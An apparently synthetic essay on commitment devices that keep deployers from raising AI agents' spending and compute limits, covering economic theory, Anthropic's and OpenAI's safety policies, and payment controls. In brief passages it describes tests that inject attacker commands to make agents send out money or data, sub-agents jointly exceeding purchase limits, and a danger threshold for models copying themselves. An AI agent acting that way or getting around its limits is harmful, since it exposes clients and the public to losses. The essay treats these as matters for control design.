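# Commitment devices that stop deployers from raising AI agents' limits on their own

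## What an agent's limits are and why a deployer might raise them

An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps, such as buying goods, writing code or running other programs, with little human input. Its deployer is the organization that runs it and benefits from its work, whether that organization built the underlying model or rents it from someone else. Deployers usually limit the money, computation, time or permissions an agent may use. A deployer that sets a limit can usually raise it too, and often earns more by doing so.

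A commitment device is an arrangement by which a party restricts its own later choices so that others can believe its promise. For AI agents, such a device gives someone other than the deployer the power to approve or refuse an increase in an agent's limits. Proposals differ mostly over who should hold that power. Candidates include payment firms, chip makers, governments and panels of outside reviewers, though some people would leave the decision with the deployer.

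### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company that buys supplies for small clinics hands the work to an AI purchasing agent. The agent compares sellers, haggles by email, places orders and pays. Each month it may commit up to $500,000 of the clinics' money, with no single payment above $20,000. It may also use 10^20 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit for an amount of AI computation), enough for a model with 100 billion active parameters to process roughly 500 million tokens (word fragments). The company switches the agent off at night, lets it order only from sellers on an approved list, and forbids it to open lines of credit.

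The spending ceiling directly limits how much the clinics can lose in a bad month. The compute budget limits losses more loosely, by restricting how many negotiations the agent can run at once and how many copies of itself it can start. Permissions determine which kinds of mistakes are possible. For example, the agent can run up debts only if it is allowed to borrow.

The supplier would usually raise a limit because the agent is doing well. It has run for six months without trouble, keeps finding bulk discounts it cannot take, and reaches its monthly ceiling by the third week. Many increases are good decisions, but the supplier collects the whole gain from an increase and bears only part of the loss when one goes wrong. Clinics may be left with stock they cannot return, or may have prepaid a seller that has since failed. Other buyers may find that the agent has bought all the surgical gloves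 in the region.

### Binding the agent leaves the deployer free

Engineers have put a lot of effort into limits that an agent cannot escape. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives a thorough example. A human starts a task, and software outside the AI model creates a signed record of what the agent may do during that session. The record includes a budget with six ceilings that the agent cannot negotiate: how far the agent may pass its authority on to other agents, how much damage the session could do in total (its "blast radius", which the software scores), how many irreversible effects the session may have, how sensitive its data may be, how far it may combine separate domains, and how much computation it may pay for.

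When an agent hands part of a job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets only the permissions that both its parent and its own role have. Its ceilings can't exceed its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against them. By default, the damage ceiling falls to 70 percent of its previous value at each handover, so a session that starts at 1 allows 0.7 after the first, 0.49 after the second and about 0.34 after the third. Muruaga proves by induction that the possible damage never increases from one handover to the next. A gateway checks every action before it happens, and nothing the model writes can alter the gateway's records.

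Muruaga tested the design on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, inserting attackers' commands straight into the agents' runs as though an attacker already controlled the model. Attempts to send data or money to outsiders succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases without the system and in none with it. The system also lowered the agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve risky steps and by 13.9 when the system refused all such steps.

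None of this constrains the deployer. The deployer sets the damage ceiling for a session, based on its own analysis of what a failure would cost its business. The threat model covers poisoned documents, compromised sub-agents and malicious low-level users, but it assumes that the policy settings, signing keys and approval service are trustworthy, and these ordinarily belong to the deployer. The guarantees also last for only one session. If the clinics' supplier decides that 10^20 FLOP is too little, it can open a new session with 10^21, and the theorem will still hold for the new limit.

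Muruaga also describes Progent, a system that sorts every change to an agent's permissions into narrowings, which take effect at once, and expansions, which need explicit approval. This comes closer to what a deployer's clients might want, but the approval step binds the deployer only if the deployer cannot instruct the approver. Keeping an agent within its limits and stopping the deployer from raising them need separate solutions. The second depends on the first, because giving an outsider control of a limit achieves little if the agent can get around it.

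### Why anyone would want fewer options

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he tells them to add more rope if he begs for release. He feels the full temptation, but he survives because the crew control the rope, cannot hear the song, and were told in advance what to do if he tried to change his orders.

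Strotz (1955) opened *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, an article about saving and spending, with those lines. He imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over several years and weights each year by how far off it is. If the weights are 1 for this year, 0.5 for next year and 0.4 for the year after, then today next year counts 1.25 times as much as the year after it (0.5 divided by 0.4). Once next year arrives, its weight is 1 and the following year's is 0.5, so the ratio is 2. The person now wants to spend more than the plan allowed, although nothing unexpected has happened.

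Strotz showed that a person who reconsiders a plan later will still want to follow it only if the weights shrink by a constant proportion, as k^t for some fixed k. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, for example, each weight is 1.25 times the next, so the ratio is the same on both dates. Any other pattern leads to what economists call time inconsistency, in which the person wants a rule when making it but wants to break it when it binds.

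Strotz describes two sensible responses. One is to adopt only plans that one will carry out. The other is to precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for one's future self. He thought the real puzzle was why people do not precommit more often. His explanation was that people do not know what they will want or what chances will come up, so they give something up to keep their options open. This uncertainty is a serious objection to any rigid limit on an agent. In January the clinics' supplier does not know what ceiling it will need in June, and a flat ban on increases would block the good ones along with the bad. This is why there is interest in devices that let a second party approve an increase.

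A company can face this problem without being short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same inconsistency in governments that have stable aims and weigh the whole future correctly. For example, a government that wants inventions has good reason to promise inventors a monopoly through patents, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it. By then the government takes the invention as given, so it ignores how the expected policy affected the inventor's decision to do the work. A deployer is in the same position when it promises clinics a ceiling, because breaking the promise becomes advantageous once the clinics have acted on it. This account fits a deployer better than Strotz's impatient consumer does, because it doesn't require the deployer's aims to change.

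*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) treats commitment as a way of influencing other people. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Announcing this limit doesn't prove it. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that makes him forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The limit is then real, and he only has to show the seller the bet to prove it.

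Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Schelling points out that this right gives the corporation the power to make a promise, since few people would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they had no recourse afterwards. Similarly, a deployer has less to offer its clients if nobody can hold it to the limit it set for its agents.

### What it takes to make the promise hold

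Suppose, using invented figures, that raising its agent's spending ceiling tenfold would earn the supplier $2 million and cause $5 million of expected harm (the possible losses weighted by their probabilities). The supplier would bear $1 million of that harm through refunds and lawsuits, and other people would bear the remaining $4 million. The supplier would therefore gain $1 million net by raising the ceiling, while everyone combined, including the supplier, would lose $3 million.

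The clinics know that higher ceilings are risky for them. They will sign contracts worth $1.5 million to the supplier if they believe a promise not to raise this ceiling.

| What happens | Contracts | Net gain from the raise | Supplier's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise; the supplier raises the ceiling | 0 | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| The clinics believe a promise; the supplier keeps it | $1.5m | 0 | $1.5m |
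| The clinics believe a promise; the supplier breaks it | $1.5m | $1.0m | $2.5m |
| The clinics disbelieve a promise; the supplier raises the ceiling | 0 | $1.0m | $1.0m |

Before the clinics sign contracts, the supplier prefers making and keeping the promise ($1.5 million) to making none ($1 million). Once they have signed, it can keep the contracts and still raise the agent's limits. The clinics can foresee this, and if they do, they will not sign, the supplier will settle for $1 million, and the harm will happen anyway. The supplier would therefore accept fees and delays worth up to $500,000 for a device that makes its promise believable.

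The supplier could easily lose that willingness. If a believed promise won only $800,000 in contracts, the supplier would do better to promise nothing and raise the ceiling, and only compulsion would stop it. The comparison with Ulysses fails here because he would have drowned along with his crew, whereas most of the harm from a badly judged raise falls on others.

How strong does the device have to be? The supplier will look for the cheapest way out, and it will take that way whenever the cost is below what the raise brings in. Write B for the earnings from the raise, H for the expected harm and s for the deployer's share of it. The gain from raising is B − sH, which here is 2 − (0.2 × 5) = 1. There are three ways out: paying the penalty, working round the meter, and winning the consent of the party that controls the limit. If these cost P, W and C, the device holds only if

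min(P, W, C) > B − sH

or, with these figures, only if the cheapest way out costs more than $1 million. A device with one enormous penalty and one cheap exit is a weak device.

A penalty deters the supplier from raising the ceiling only if its expected cost exceeds what the supplier would gain. A fine of $3 million with a one-in-four chance of enforcement costs the supplier $750,000 on average, which is too little to deter it. The odds of enforcement would have to exceed one in three. A deployer with few assets cannot credibly promise to pay a large fine at all, a difficulty that Schelling noted for contractors with nothing to lose in a lawsuit. The clinics' right to cancel their contracts after a breach also serves as a penalty, provided they find out about the breach.

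The meter is whatever counts the use of the limited resource, such as a card issuer's ledger or a counter on a chip. A supplier works around the meter by getting the benefits of a higher limit while keeping the count below the old one. If the supplier could restructure its business to do this for $200,000, even a $50 million fine for raising the official limit would have no effect, because the supplier would never raise it.

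Of the ways out of a commitment, people most easily forget consent, which Schelling found in his own example. The seller can offer the third party to the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party expects to collect nothing otherwise, so it has good reason to accept. The clinics' supplier can do the same. Suppose the $3 million fine would go to the outside party whose consent the raise requires. That party receives the money only if the supplier commits a breach, which the supplier won't do if it is certain to lose $3 million. Paying $300,000 for a waiver, meaning consent to set the limit aside, would leave the outside party $300,000 better off and the supplier $700,000 better off, regardless of the size of the fine.

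Schelling suggests two ways to keep a bet from being renegotiated. The committed party can bet with many people at once, so that buying them all off becomes prohibitively expensive. K-of-n approval applies a similar idea to agents by requiring at least k of n named parties to sign a change. Alternatively, the committed party can bet with an institution whose whole business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

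A deployer can sometimes win an outside approver's consent without paying for it. Schelling borrows Arthur Smithies's term "coercive deficiency" for the habit of spending an annual budget so early that the need for more becomes irresistible. An agent that has spent its monthly budget by the 12th, while clinics are short of syringes, puts the approver under the same pressure. Releasing the budget weekly would reduce that pressure.

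The threshold can move. If courts made the supplier bear two fifths of the harm, the supplier would gain nothing from the raise and no device would be needed. If a more capable agent earned $4 million from the same raise, the supplier's gain would be $3 million, and a device whose cheapest exit costs $2 million would fail even though no one had changed it. Patell and Guest (2026) describe a similar danger in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which considers how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. A cost that looks large today may look trivial to a party that has since become far more powerful, and the people who made the promise may no longer be in charge. Both worries also apply to companies, though the stakes are much lower.

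They also distinguish two approaches that are easily confused. "Tying hands" increases what a deployer loses by breaking a promise, for example through a fine, and that loss has to exceed the gain from breaking it, as in the model above. A "foreclosure guarantee" removes the option of breaking the promise, or nearly does, as when a payment card declines the transaction. But the issuer can reset even the card, so it still matters how hard it is to get the issuer's consent.

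### Four questions to ask of any device

The first question about a limit is who holds it, meaning whose consent is needed to raise it. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer's agent can pay no more than $16,000 under authority from a board of directors that cannot meet again for several months. Nobody can raise the limit before then, but the board is on the buyer's side and can authorise any amount when it meets. A deployer whose own finance director holds the limit can get consent with a phone call. An outside holder may be little harder to persuade if it earns a percentage of everything the agent spends.

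People often cannot observe what they care about, and Schelling notes that they then have to base bargains on something they can observe. Employers who want skill and effort from salespeople, for instance, pay them based on sales. The clinics care about harm, but a meter counts dollars or FLOP. The less closely that count tracks harm, the more harm a deployer can do while staying under the limit.

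A threat to punish a breach loses its purpose once it has failed to deter the breach. Schelling argues that both sides may then prefer to find an excuse not to carry it out, and any room for discretion gives them one. For example, clinics that depend on a supplier's delivery next week may not want anyone to shut the supplier down for a breach. So it matters whether the penalty applies automatically or someone has to impose it. It also matters whether the penalty covers small increases, because one that applies only to sudden large increases would miss a rise of 5 percent a month, which more than doubles a limit in fifteen months.

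Finally, a commitment depends on its amendment rule, which sets who may change a limit and who may change the rule itself. If the supplier's board can replace the outside holder by passing a resolution, the easiest way out is a single board meeting, however independent the holder looks on paper. A promise that a company can rewrite alone has the same weakness, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its commitment to pause. Ulysses dealt with the problem by ordering his crew to tie him tighter if he begged for release. A deployer can rarely go that far, because some increases are right and somebody has to be able to grant them, so the rule needs to protect that person's appointment as well as the limit.

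## The view that deployers should keep the decision and bind themselves

If someone must be able to approve a good increase in an agent's limits, the obvious candidate is the deployer. It could publish the limits and promise to follow a fixed procedure before raising them, without giving any outsider a veto. The largest AI companies have governed their own models in roughly this way since 2023.

### Why the deployer might be the right judge

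The deployer usually knows the most. The clinics' supplier has six months of its agent's emails and orders, and an outside approver would have to get most of its information from the supplier. AI developers sometimes find even their own directors too far from the work. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped specifying its safety tests in advance. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical to have the board approve them beforehand.

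A deployer can also act quickly. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It did not need a regulator's agreement first. But the devices discussed here require permission only for raising limits, so they would delay only increases, and a deployer could still slow down whenever it liked.

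Another argument for this view is that a deployer held responsible for its mistakes has a reason to get the limit right, while an outside approver may face no consequences for a bad decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. He also thinks liability alone is not enough, in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The clinics' supplier, for example, would bear only a fifth of the expected harm from raising the limit.

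### Losing ground to rivals

AI companies rely most on an argument about competition. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", as Anthropic put it, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. OpenAI made a similar complaint after suspending some of its own training in 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

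The clinics' supplier could face the same problem. If it keeps its promise and an unbound rival takes $600,000 of its other business (another invented figure), it is left with $900,000, less than the $1 million it would make by promising nothing. The public isn't much safer either, since the rival's agent may buy up all the surgical gloves instead.

This is a good argument for binding all the companies rather than one alone, and the companies draw that conclusion themselves. OpenAI asks for common standards. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern every relevant developer. Amodei, in a line that thezvi quotes, writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". So the view's most prominent defenders treat self-binding as a temporary measure until their rivals are bound too.

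A company bound by a limit its competitors don't have loses less if its customers want that limit. The clinics, for example, will pay their supplier for one. A limit on a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) mostly protects members of the public, who have no contract with the developer. The competition argument is therefore stronger for AI developers than for a company running a purchasing agent.

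Even developers may lose less than they appear to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he tells recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to let the companies they turned down know why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the fullest test of self-binding so far. It governs how the company develops and releases models but doesn't set a budget for any agent, so it is evidence about whether a company can bind itself but not about how well a spending ceiling would work.

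In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without help. Each level required security measures for storing a model and further measures for letting anyone use it. Anthropic committed to pause training, delay release, or both, whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the requirements for them. The company called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government's discussions of the subject, and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

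Anthropic planned to run a set of tests for dangerous abilities every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computation that training would have taken without improvements in method. Anthropic aimed to have the tests trigger at about a sixth of the level that worried it, so that a model just under the trigger at one test could reach at most four sixths of the dangerous level by the next.

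If a test triggered before the next level's security measures were ready, the company had to stop training and investigate. If staff concluded that the test had been too cautious, they had to write a new one and amend the policy before resuming training. If the danger was real, training had to remain paused until the measures were in place. If a model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and senior managers would consider deleting them.

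Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, which makes the promise to pause easier to keep. In a footnote, it rejected a version of the competition argument, writing that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk but that this would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to do so.

Under a rule Anthropic announced with the policy, its board of directors could change all of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that helps choose its directors. The Trust could not veto changes, though later versions of the policy gave it more responsibilities. Anthropic had to record any change in the document before acting on it. The company also said it might loosen the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, but only after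 consulting governments and making its case in public as far as possible. Oddly, ordinary amendments required neither of these steps.

### How the promise ended

Anthropic amended the policy three times before it dropped the pause. According to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026), it finished one round of tests three days late in the policy's first year. In response, it extended the testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, saying the old timetable had led to rushed work. It also gave up the sixfold safety buffer, because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop, and it first applied level 3 later that month.

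Anthropic gave a reason for each change and tightened some rules by adding new danger thresholds. Still, it was rewriting a standard that it had to meet itself, in steps too small to draw much attention. The central promise survived all three rounds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) begins with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

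Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it leads the field with a highly capable model, and this promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, and it must then do at least as well. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, and Anthropic itself judges which situation it is in.

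The company took on new duties in exchange. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it calls non-binding. If a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important details, an outside reviewer must see the fuller text and comment publicly, but cannot stop the company from going ahead. The chief executive and a designated officer make that decision, but the board and the Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose.

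By 26 May 2026 Anthropic had issued three further versions, up to 3.3, and none restored the promise. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, but that freedom gives nobody else anything to rely on.

### The company's reasons and the mast

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite partly by the difficulty of measuring risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time the trials finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And some safeguards for future models looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, had described the highest of its security standards as "currently not possible". Anthropic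 considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped devise such policies in 2023 and worked on the rewrite as an Anthropic employee, also expected people assessing models to describe risks more honestly once their findings no longer had drastic consequences. Under the old rules, they knew that a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds might commit the company to a pause lasting years.

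It is the best of these reasons, because it applies to any limit that depends on the deployer's own measurements. If the supplier's staff score the agent's mistakes, and a bad score freezes the budget, they will be tempted to score generously. Softening the consequence is one remedy, but the other is to have somebody else do the scoring.

Karnofsky also wrote the remark about the mast, conceding that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was "binding ourselves to the mast" and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He thought that unilateral promises to pause had never been a good idea, and that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change a great deal. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them to the mast. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions.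 Critics had understood the "living document" language to mean that Anthropic would adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not that it would remove the rule that made them compulsory.

Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that early proposals for such policies had suggested escape clauses in case other developers rushed ahead. The 2023 text is fairly clear that Anthropic made a promise with no exception for ordinary competition, and that its board could withdraw the promise under a rule in the same document. Anthropic followed that rule. The charge of a broken promise is fair if Anthropic promised to pause, but much weaker if it promised to pause only until the board decided otherwise. A promise of the second kind is hardly worth making, because it leaves the board free to reverse it, whereas Ulysses told his crew to ignore his later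 orders.

Anthropic dropped the promise before the temptation to break it arose. It said that the dangerous race it feared had not yet begun and that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. This fits Strotz's advice to adopt only plans that one will carry out, and it is more honest than leaving a promise in place and breaking it later. It also means nobody has seen whether the 2023 commitment would have held under pressure.

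### OpenAI's internal reviewers

OpenAI gives more of the work to a standing internal group. Under the current version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI confirmed in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that its leaders make the final decisions. It also said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a similar allowance for competition ten months later.

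OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before each stage of a model's life, from research to use by staff to public release. Leaders may take these decisions to an internal group, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, oversees them.

That committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had formally asked for a model to be delayed on two occasions and had often requested more data before a final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, calls this limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job, and notes that the committee can halt a release. This is probably the best evidence for self-binding in this section, because people inside the organisation used a power that slowed it down.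 It is unclear whether they would also ask for a delay that would lose OpenAI its lead.

OpenAI is still rewriting the rules that the committee oversees. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the company was looking to revise the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described structured, evidence-based safety arguments as an "aspirational north star" and said the company was working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separately covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, and the company expects to update it as its processes and those duties change.

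The four questions from the previous section give similar answers for both companies.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | OpenAI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the limit? | The company, bound by its own test results | The chief executive and one officer; in some cases also the board and the Trust | The company's leaders; a board committee can halt releases |
| What does the meter count? | Dangerous abilities, at set intervals | Overall risk, as argued in a written report | Dangerous abilities, judged against two thresholds |
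| What follows a breach? | A pause that the company imposes on itself | Internal investigation and public criticism | Delay, if the committee asks for it |
| Who can change the rule? | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, after consulting the Trust | OpenAI |

Version 3.0 differs from the 2023 policy in the first three rows. The fourth row stayed the same, and it allowed Anthropic to change the others.

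### What publication, board approval and notice add

A company that keeps control over amendments can still make them awkward for itself, most simply by publishing each version. Anthropic leaves old versions of its policy online, many with the changes marked, so anyone can compare the 2023 promise with the 2026 text. If a supplier quietly edits a configuration file, the clinics have nothing to compare.

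However, publication helps only if the deployer actually follows the published rule. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's AI law separate from its own policy, and worries that companies will give regulators one document while following another.

Board approval brings in people who did not propose the change. But directors are on the company's side, like the board in Schelling's example. They must also consult the Trust, which is not on the company's side, but they remain free to disagree with it.

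Advance notice could do more, but Anthropic has promised very little of it. The 2023 version of its policy required the company to record a change before implementing it. Version 3.0 lets the company publish new text on the day the text takes effect. Neither version sets a minimum number of days' notice.

A fixed notice period would matter a good deal for the clinics. Suppose their $1.5 million in contracts and the supplier's $1 million net gain from raising the ceiling both accrue evenly over a year, and the clinics can cancel at any time. If the supplier raises the ceiling secretly and the clinics take six months to find out and leave, it collects $750,000 from the contracts and the full $1 million from the raise. That total of $1.75 million is more than the $1.5 million it would get by keeping its word. If it must give three months' notice and the clinics leave when the notice expires,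 it collects $375,000 from the contracts and $750,000 from nine months of the higher ceiling, or $1.125 million in all, so it would make more by keeping its word. Notice works here because the clinics can withdraw their business. Members of the public worried about a frontier model would learn of the change earlier but could do little except complain.

A company can also weaken a promise without amending it, by deciding what its words mean. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that in November staff from four outside organisations became "embedded assessors", but none of them could read the company's internal messages, and at least one organisation had to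 involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who were not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It may do so, but OpenAI decides whether the access it grants counts as "employee-like".

Defenders of self-binding can answer that publicly going back on a promise harms a company enough to act as a penalty. Karnofsky originally hoped that this kind of embarrassment would make the policies work, even if the promises could be broken. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the level 3 safeguards into effect in 2025. The non-binding goals may work in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one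 of them, an automated method for finding holes in its own safeguards, almost three months before the target date, though Anthropic both set that goal and judged whether it had been met.

By Anthropic's account, though, the level 3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost. A long pause would have cost far more, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause despite the prospect of embarrassment. A commercial penalty afterwards is also hard to find. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at $2 trillion on its first day of stock market trading, nine months after version 3.0, and at about $1.3 trillion by the end of November. Many other things move a share price, and nobody can count the reversals that companies considered but abandoned for fear of the reaction. Still, none of these cases shows a company keeping such a promise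 at great expense, which would have changed my reading of the record.

Developers may sometimes benefit from restraint. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its six-week delay on 30 November. Amodei called such delays costly, and six weeks is a substantial time when leading American developers are often only months apart. But no promise required Anthropic to delay or determined for how long, so the episode shows that it was willing to delay but provides little evidence about whether developers can bind themselves.

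On the same day, Anthropic adopted a rule that is closer to a limit on an agent than anything in its scaling policy. The company will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei hopes to formalise such voluntary steps over time. Until then, Anthropic can shorten or drop the wait without asking anyone.

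## The view that banks and payment firms should hold spending ceilings

Anthropic can cut short its own 14-day wait because no one outside the company has to act. The clinics' supplier, however, cannot pay a seller unless a bank, card issuer or wallet provider moves the money, and that firm can refuse. The firm's ledger also already tracks what the agent spends. Payment firms could therefore control spending ceilings mostly with systems they already have.

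According to the consultancy Thoughtworks, the Bank of England has warned that existing frameworks did not anticipate autonomous agents, and has raised the need for related safeguards in the form of circuit breakers or kill switches. These would stop payments in an emergency, whereas a spending ceiling applies to every payment.

### Paying by card

Rain, an American company that issues cards for businesses to give to their agents, launched spending controls in June 2026. The Paypers (2026) reports that the business running the agents can limit which sellers the agents can pay, how much and how often they can pay, how many cards are active and when each card expires. A payment outside those settings doesn't go through.

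Suppose the clinics' supplier uses a card like this. It is the 20th of the month, the agent has spent $470,000, and it is about to buy $18,000 of syringes.

1. Before any of this, the supplier's administrator created a virtual card (a card number without the plastic) and set its limits: $20,000 per payment, $500,000 per month, approved sellers only, expiring on 31 December.
2. The agent agrees the order and gives the seller the card number.
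3. The seller's payment processor sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer. The request states the amount and identifies the seller.
4. The issuer's software checks the request against the card's settings. The payment is under $20,000, the month's total would come to $488,000, the seller is on the list, and the card has not expired.
5. The issuer approves the payment and adds $18,000 to the running total straight away, although the seller will receive the money later.

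If the agent then tries to buy $15,000 worth of gloves, the issuer refuses because the total would reach $503,000, and nothing the agent writes can reverse the refusal.

The supplier can change the spending ceiling in a minute. For the wider range of payments that Rain handles, such as transfers to businesses, any change to the terms needs a human administrator. But that administrator works for the business that runs the agents, so the control restricts the agent and not the supplier.

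The issuer also knows little about what the agent is doing. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. An agent that takes a cheaper quote from another seller stays under the card's limit but exceeds its authority. A list of approved sellers would catch that purchase, but it would not catch an agent that buys up a region's surgical gloves from approved sellers through a series of permitted orders.

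### Spending from a prefunded balance

A prefunded balance is simpler. Someone deposits $500,000, and the provider subtracts each payment and refuses any that exceeds what remains, so the agent cannot run up a debt. Sponge, a Rain customer, offers a version of this, issuing virtual cards against users' balances of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value.

Here, whoever can add money can raise the ceiling. If the supplier can top up the balance, or has told its bank to do so automatically whenever the balance runs low, the ceiling does little to restrain it. The clinics could instead make the deposits themselves and tell the provider to accept money from nobody else, so that the supplier would have to ask them for more. If the provider accepted other deposits, the supplier could add its own money, which would not endanger the clinics' funds but would let the agent buy more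 gloves.

A balance limits how much an agent can spend in total, but not how quickly. An agent with $500,000 can spend it all on the first morning, so the provider still needs a per-payment limit, or the clinics need to deposit smaller sums more often.

### Signing a mandate in advance

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 as a common standard for agents' purchases. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added payments that an agent makes while its user is away. The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the agent may do. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the process.

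The agent drafts an "open" mandate listing the limits on its task. Software with no AI model in it shows the draft to the user, obtains consent and signs it. The signed mandate includes the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it. The user can then leave. Once the agent has filled a cart, the seller signs the details of the sale, and the agent signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase. The agent sends both mandates to the credential provider, the firm that supplies the card or account details. That firm must verify the signatures and every limit before it releases a payment token. The seller separately checks that the user allowed these goods, and the seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this sale.

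The limits can cover the amount of each payment, the payees, the dates, the number of payments and the total budget. For a budget, the checking firm adds the new payment to everything the agent has already spent under the same mandate:

new payment + earlier payments under this mandate ≤ budget

With a budget of $500,000 and $488,000 already spent, a payment of $12,000 passes and one of $12,001 fails.

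Whoever signs the mandate sets the ceiling. AP2 allows either the user or the company providing the agent to sign, and the supplier could be both. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also lets one organisation play every role in a transaction, including the credential provider's. If the supplier wants a higher ceiling, it can sign a valid new mandate for $5 million.

None of the eight payment limits that AP2 defines requires an outside party's signature. Developers may add new kinds of limit, so a new one could require the clinics to sign any budget above $500,000. But the supplier could still sign a mandate that leaves this limit out. The limit would bind the supplier only if the credential provider had a rule of refusing every mandate without it.

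The protocol's protection against overlapping purchases has a similar gap. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two others, each also allowed to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. Under AP2, an agent is not supposed to approve a second purchase under a mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first failed, unless the mandate allows repeated payments. *ActWithin* (2026) notes that AP2's guidance puts this check in ordinary software around the agent's signing key. That software would normally belong to the deployer. Payment firms "may" reject overlapping purchases, but a device meant to bind the deployer would have to require them to do so.

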